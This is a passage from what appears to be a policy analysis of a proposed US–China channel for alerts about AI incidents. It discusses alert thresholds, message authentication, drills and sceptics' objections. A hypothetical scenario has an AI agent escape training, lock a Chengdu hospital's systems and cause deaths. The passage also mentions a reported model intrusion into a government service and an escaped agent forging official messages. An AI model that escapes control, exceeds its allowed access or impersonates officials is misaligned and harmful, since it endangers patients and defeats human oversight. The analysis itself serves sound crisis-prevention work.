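Public reports in early December did not show whether the November round had taken place. The Taiwanese outlet UDN gave a date of 27 November and said officials were preparing the round through the two countries' trade negotiations (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*). On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri described it in Caixin only as planned for that month (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, 2026). Either government could also say that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen counted as the round, because Bessent had said the meeting would advance the dialogue.

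| | What officials have said | What is still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A serious incident involving a country's own models (Bessent) | How serious, and which models count |
| Contacts | Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the September talks | Which offices would send and receive alerts, and whether anyone is on duty at night |
| Speed | "Swift" notice | Any deadline |
| Response | Nothing specific | Whether the recipient must reply, and whether the sender must help |
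| Operation | Both governments agreed to create the channel | Whether it is running |

The trigger is hard to apply when an AI system's nationality is unclear. A Chinese company could train a model and release it for anyone to download, and criminals in a third country could run it on rented computers in Malaysia. If it damaged an American power station, Beijing could reasonably say that neither the operator nor the territory was Chinese, and Washington could reasonably reply that the model was Chinese.

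Setting the threshold for an alert is also difficult. If every unauthorised login by an AI agent counts, recipients will get so many alerts that they stop reading them carefully. If only deaths count, the first alert may come too late to prevent any. The governments could exchange a monthly list of minor incidents and send an urgent alert whenever an agent is out of its operators' control or has reached a hospital, a power grid or a military network. The monthly list would also give officials a regular reason to communicate.

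### An AI agent disables a hospital

Suppose an American company is training an AI agent to find flaws in software. The agent gets out onto the internet, enters a hospital network in Chengdu, and locks the patient records and the system that controls the drug pumps. It is 2 a.m. in San Francisco and early evening in Chengdu. Nurses set the pumps by hand, but two patients die. A milder version of the first step has already happened. EconoTimes reported that, according to OpenAI, one of its models had entered closed parts of an Australian government health statistics service during a training and evaluation exercise in June 2026.

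The company has to notice first. Its engineers may see only that the agent has used an unexpected amount of network traffic, and may need hours to work out where it went. Once they know, its lawyers will worry about admitting responsibility for two deaths, and its managers about revealing how the model works. California's 2025 law on advanced AI gives companies 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Chinese rules that came into force in November 2025 require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within an hour. Beijing may therefore hear from the hospital most of a day before Washington hears from the company.

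The American government then has to work out what it knows and whether to tell Beijing. A report to a California agency does not automatically reach the White House. Cyber officials will want to check the company's account, and intelligence officers may object to any message that reveals what they can see on Chinese networks. Without an agreed threshold, someone also has to argue that the incident is serious enough to justify a message, and other officials can argue for waiting until morning.

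The next problem is finding the right person in Beijing. The known contacts are a treasury secretary and a vice-premier who negotiate about trade, and neither runs a team that can tell a hospital how to unlock its computers. If the alert goes to a duty officer instead, he may understand it but not dare to answer, so the centralised system that delayed the first conversations in 2001 could delay this one too.

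By the time the message reaches the Chinese leader, his security services have probably told him that an American system is attacking a hospital. The report is accurate, but he would hear the same thing if the attack were deliberate. The robot attack in RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario left American players unsure whom to blame, whereas here Beijing may identify the right company within hours and still misjudge Washington's intentions. The Belgrade bombing is a discouraging precedent, because the Chinese government did not accept the American explanation that a database error was to blame.

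An early alert could make it easier to believe that the attack was an accident. Suppose Beijing initially puts the chance that it was deliberate at 30 per cent. It expects Washington to report a real accident within the first hour only half of the time, because of delays at the company. After a deliberate attack, Washington would claim an accident that early only 5 per cent of the time, because doing so would give up its anonymity. An alert in the first hour would therefore cut Beijing's estimate to 4 per cent, while an hour without one would raise it to 45 per cent. Once Chinese investigators had publicly named the company, Washington would probably call the attack an accident whether or not it was one. If Beijing expects that claim after 95 per cent of accidents and 90 per cent of deliberate attacks, hearing it would lower the estimate only from 45 to 44 per cent.

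These figures are invented, but they show how an incident channel could make matters worse. Beijing would read little into an hour of silence if there were no channel, but with one it would see the silence as a sign of guilt, even if the company had not yet told anybody in Washington. The danger is greatest if Beijing expects alerts to arrive faster than American companies can produce them, so it would help if the two governments told each other how long a report usually takes.

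The alert could also include practical help, for example instructions for unlocking the hospital's records. Chinese engineers might not want to run American commands on a network that an American system had just attacked, but they could test them first on a single disconnected computer. If the records opened, the message would help the patients whatever Beijing believed about its sender. To offer more, the company would have to hand over logs of what the agent did, which might reveal methods for breaking into other systems.

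If the agent is Chinese and the hospital is in Ohio, the company would probably report faster, because Chinese authorities have more control over it, but telling Washington would be a political decision. Judging by the record, American officials should expect a long silence even after an accident. They would probably also suspect a deliberate attack, since Bessent had complained about the use of Chinese models in cyberattacks in the same interview where he praised the agreement on military AI.

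### Proving who sent the message

A criminal group, a third government or the escaped agent itself could send Beijing a message in an American official's name, claiming that the attack on the Chengdu hospital was deliberate. In June 2025, someone used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice and writing, and contacted at least three foreign ministers through a messaging app. Even a leader who has met his counterpart four times in a year may overestimate his ability to tell the real voice from an imitation.

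The usual answer is to verify a message through equipment and procedure rather than by the caller's voice. An alert can carry a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The recipient can also call back on a number agreed in advance or ask an embassy to confirm. Each check takes time, so it helps to immediately take any steps that would make sense even if the message were fake, such as disconnecting other hospitals from the affected network.

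Digital signatures may soon become less reliable. City News Service's *Daily Buzz* (2026) reported on 4 December that a group of large American technology companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Apple, had urged organisations to replace their encryption quickly because AI systems could break existing methods. The head of one of the companies later played down how immediate the threat was. Many digital signatures depend on the same kinds of mathematical problem as the encryption, so a machine that could solve those problems might also be able to forge an alert. Newer signature methods don't depend on those problems. The two governments could also exchange secret codes by courier, as Washington and Moscow did for their first hotline.

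Even a perfectly authenticated message can contain a lie, or an honest mistake that an official has copied from the company's first report.

### Regular contact and drills

Kelly and colleagues argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. According to an EconoTimes summary of his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche says the two countries still lack shared criteria for sending a notice and a common understanding of how to respond to one. He warns that one side could mistake a technical fault for an attack. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggested starting by sharing non-sensitive technical information.

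A daily test message would also make silence easier to interpret. Suppose there is a one in five chance that Beijing would deliberately refuse to answer in a crisis. If Chinese duty officers normally answer 99 tests out of 100, there is a 96 per cent chance that silence after an alert is deliberate. If they normally miss half the tests, the chance is only 33 per cent, and the Americans should first check for a broken link or an unstaffed desk. Officials who concluded that the silence was deliberate would stop resending the same message and try another route, though they still would not know the reason for the silence.

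A drill could use the hospital scenario, with real duty officers at both ends, an AI company taking part, and no advance notice of the start time. The organisers would record when the company told its government, when the alert reached the other country, and when a senior official read it. But a drill would not test whether anyone answers in a real crisis, the step that has failed most often, because a duty officer can safely answer an exercise message without anyone having to decide whether the Chinese government is angry.

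The governments could partly avoid this problem by approving an acknowledgement in advance. The duty officer would confirm receipt of the alert and name the office he was sending it to, without accepting the American account or promising anything. That would be much less than a conversation between leaders, but more than American officials got in the first hours after the 2001 collision.

### The sceptics' case

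Chan himself warned that distrust between the governments could hinder progress, and the record gives reason for doubt. Beijing has stopped military talks over disputes about Taiwan and could stop answering AI alerts for the same reason. No treaty protects the channel's work, and the arrangement depends heavily on two presidents who currently get on. Trump, who leaves office in January 2029, told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

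In Caixin, Abiri welcomes the channel as a good first step but criticizes it on different grounds, because incident notices work only after something has gone wrong. He thinks the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. On this view, Washington is offering to warn Beijing about accidents while the US president opposes rules that might prevent them.

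If American companies can explain their accidents through an official channel, they may take more risks with their agents, and some of the harm would fall on Chinese hospitals. This resembles the old Chinese complaint about patrols. A government could also attack deliberately and use the channel to report the attack as an accident. Independent inspectors with access to the company's logs would make both abuses harder, but neither government has publicly offered to let the other's experts see those logs.

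The sceptics' case against having the channel at all is weaker. An alert that tells Chinese doctors how to reopen their records is worth sending even if Beijing never replies, and the Chinese government can see that the instructions work without trusting Washington.
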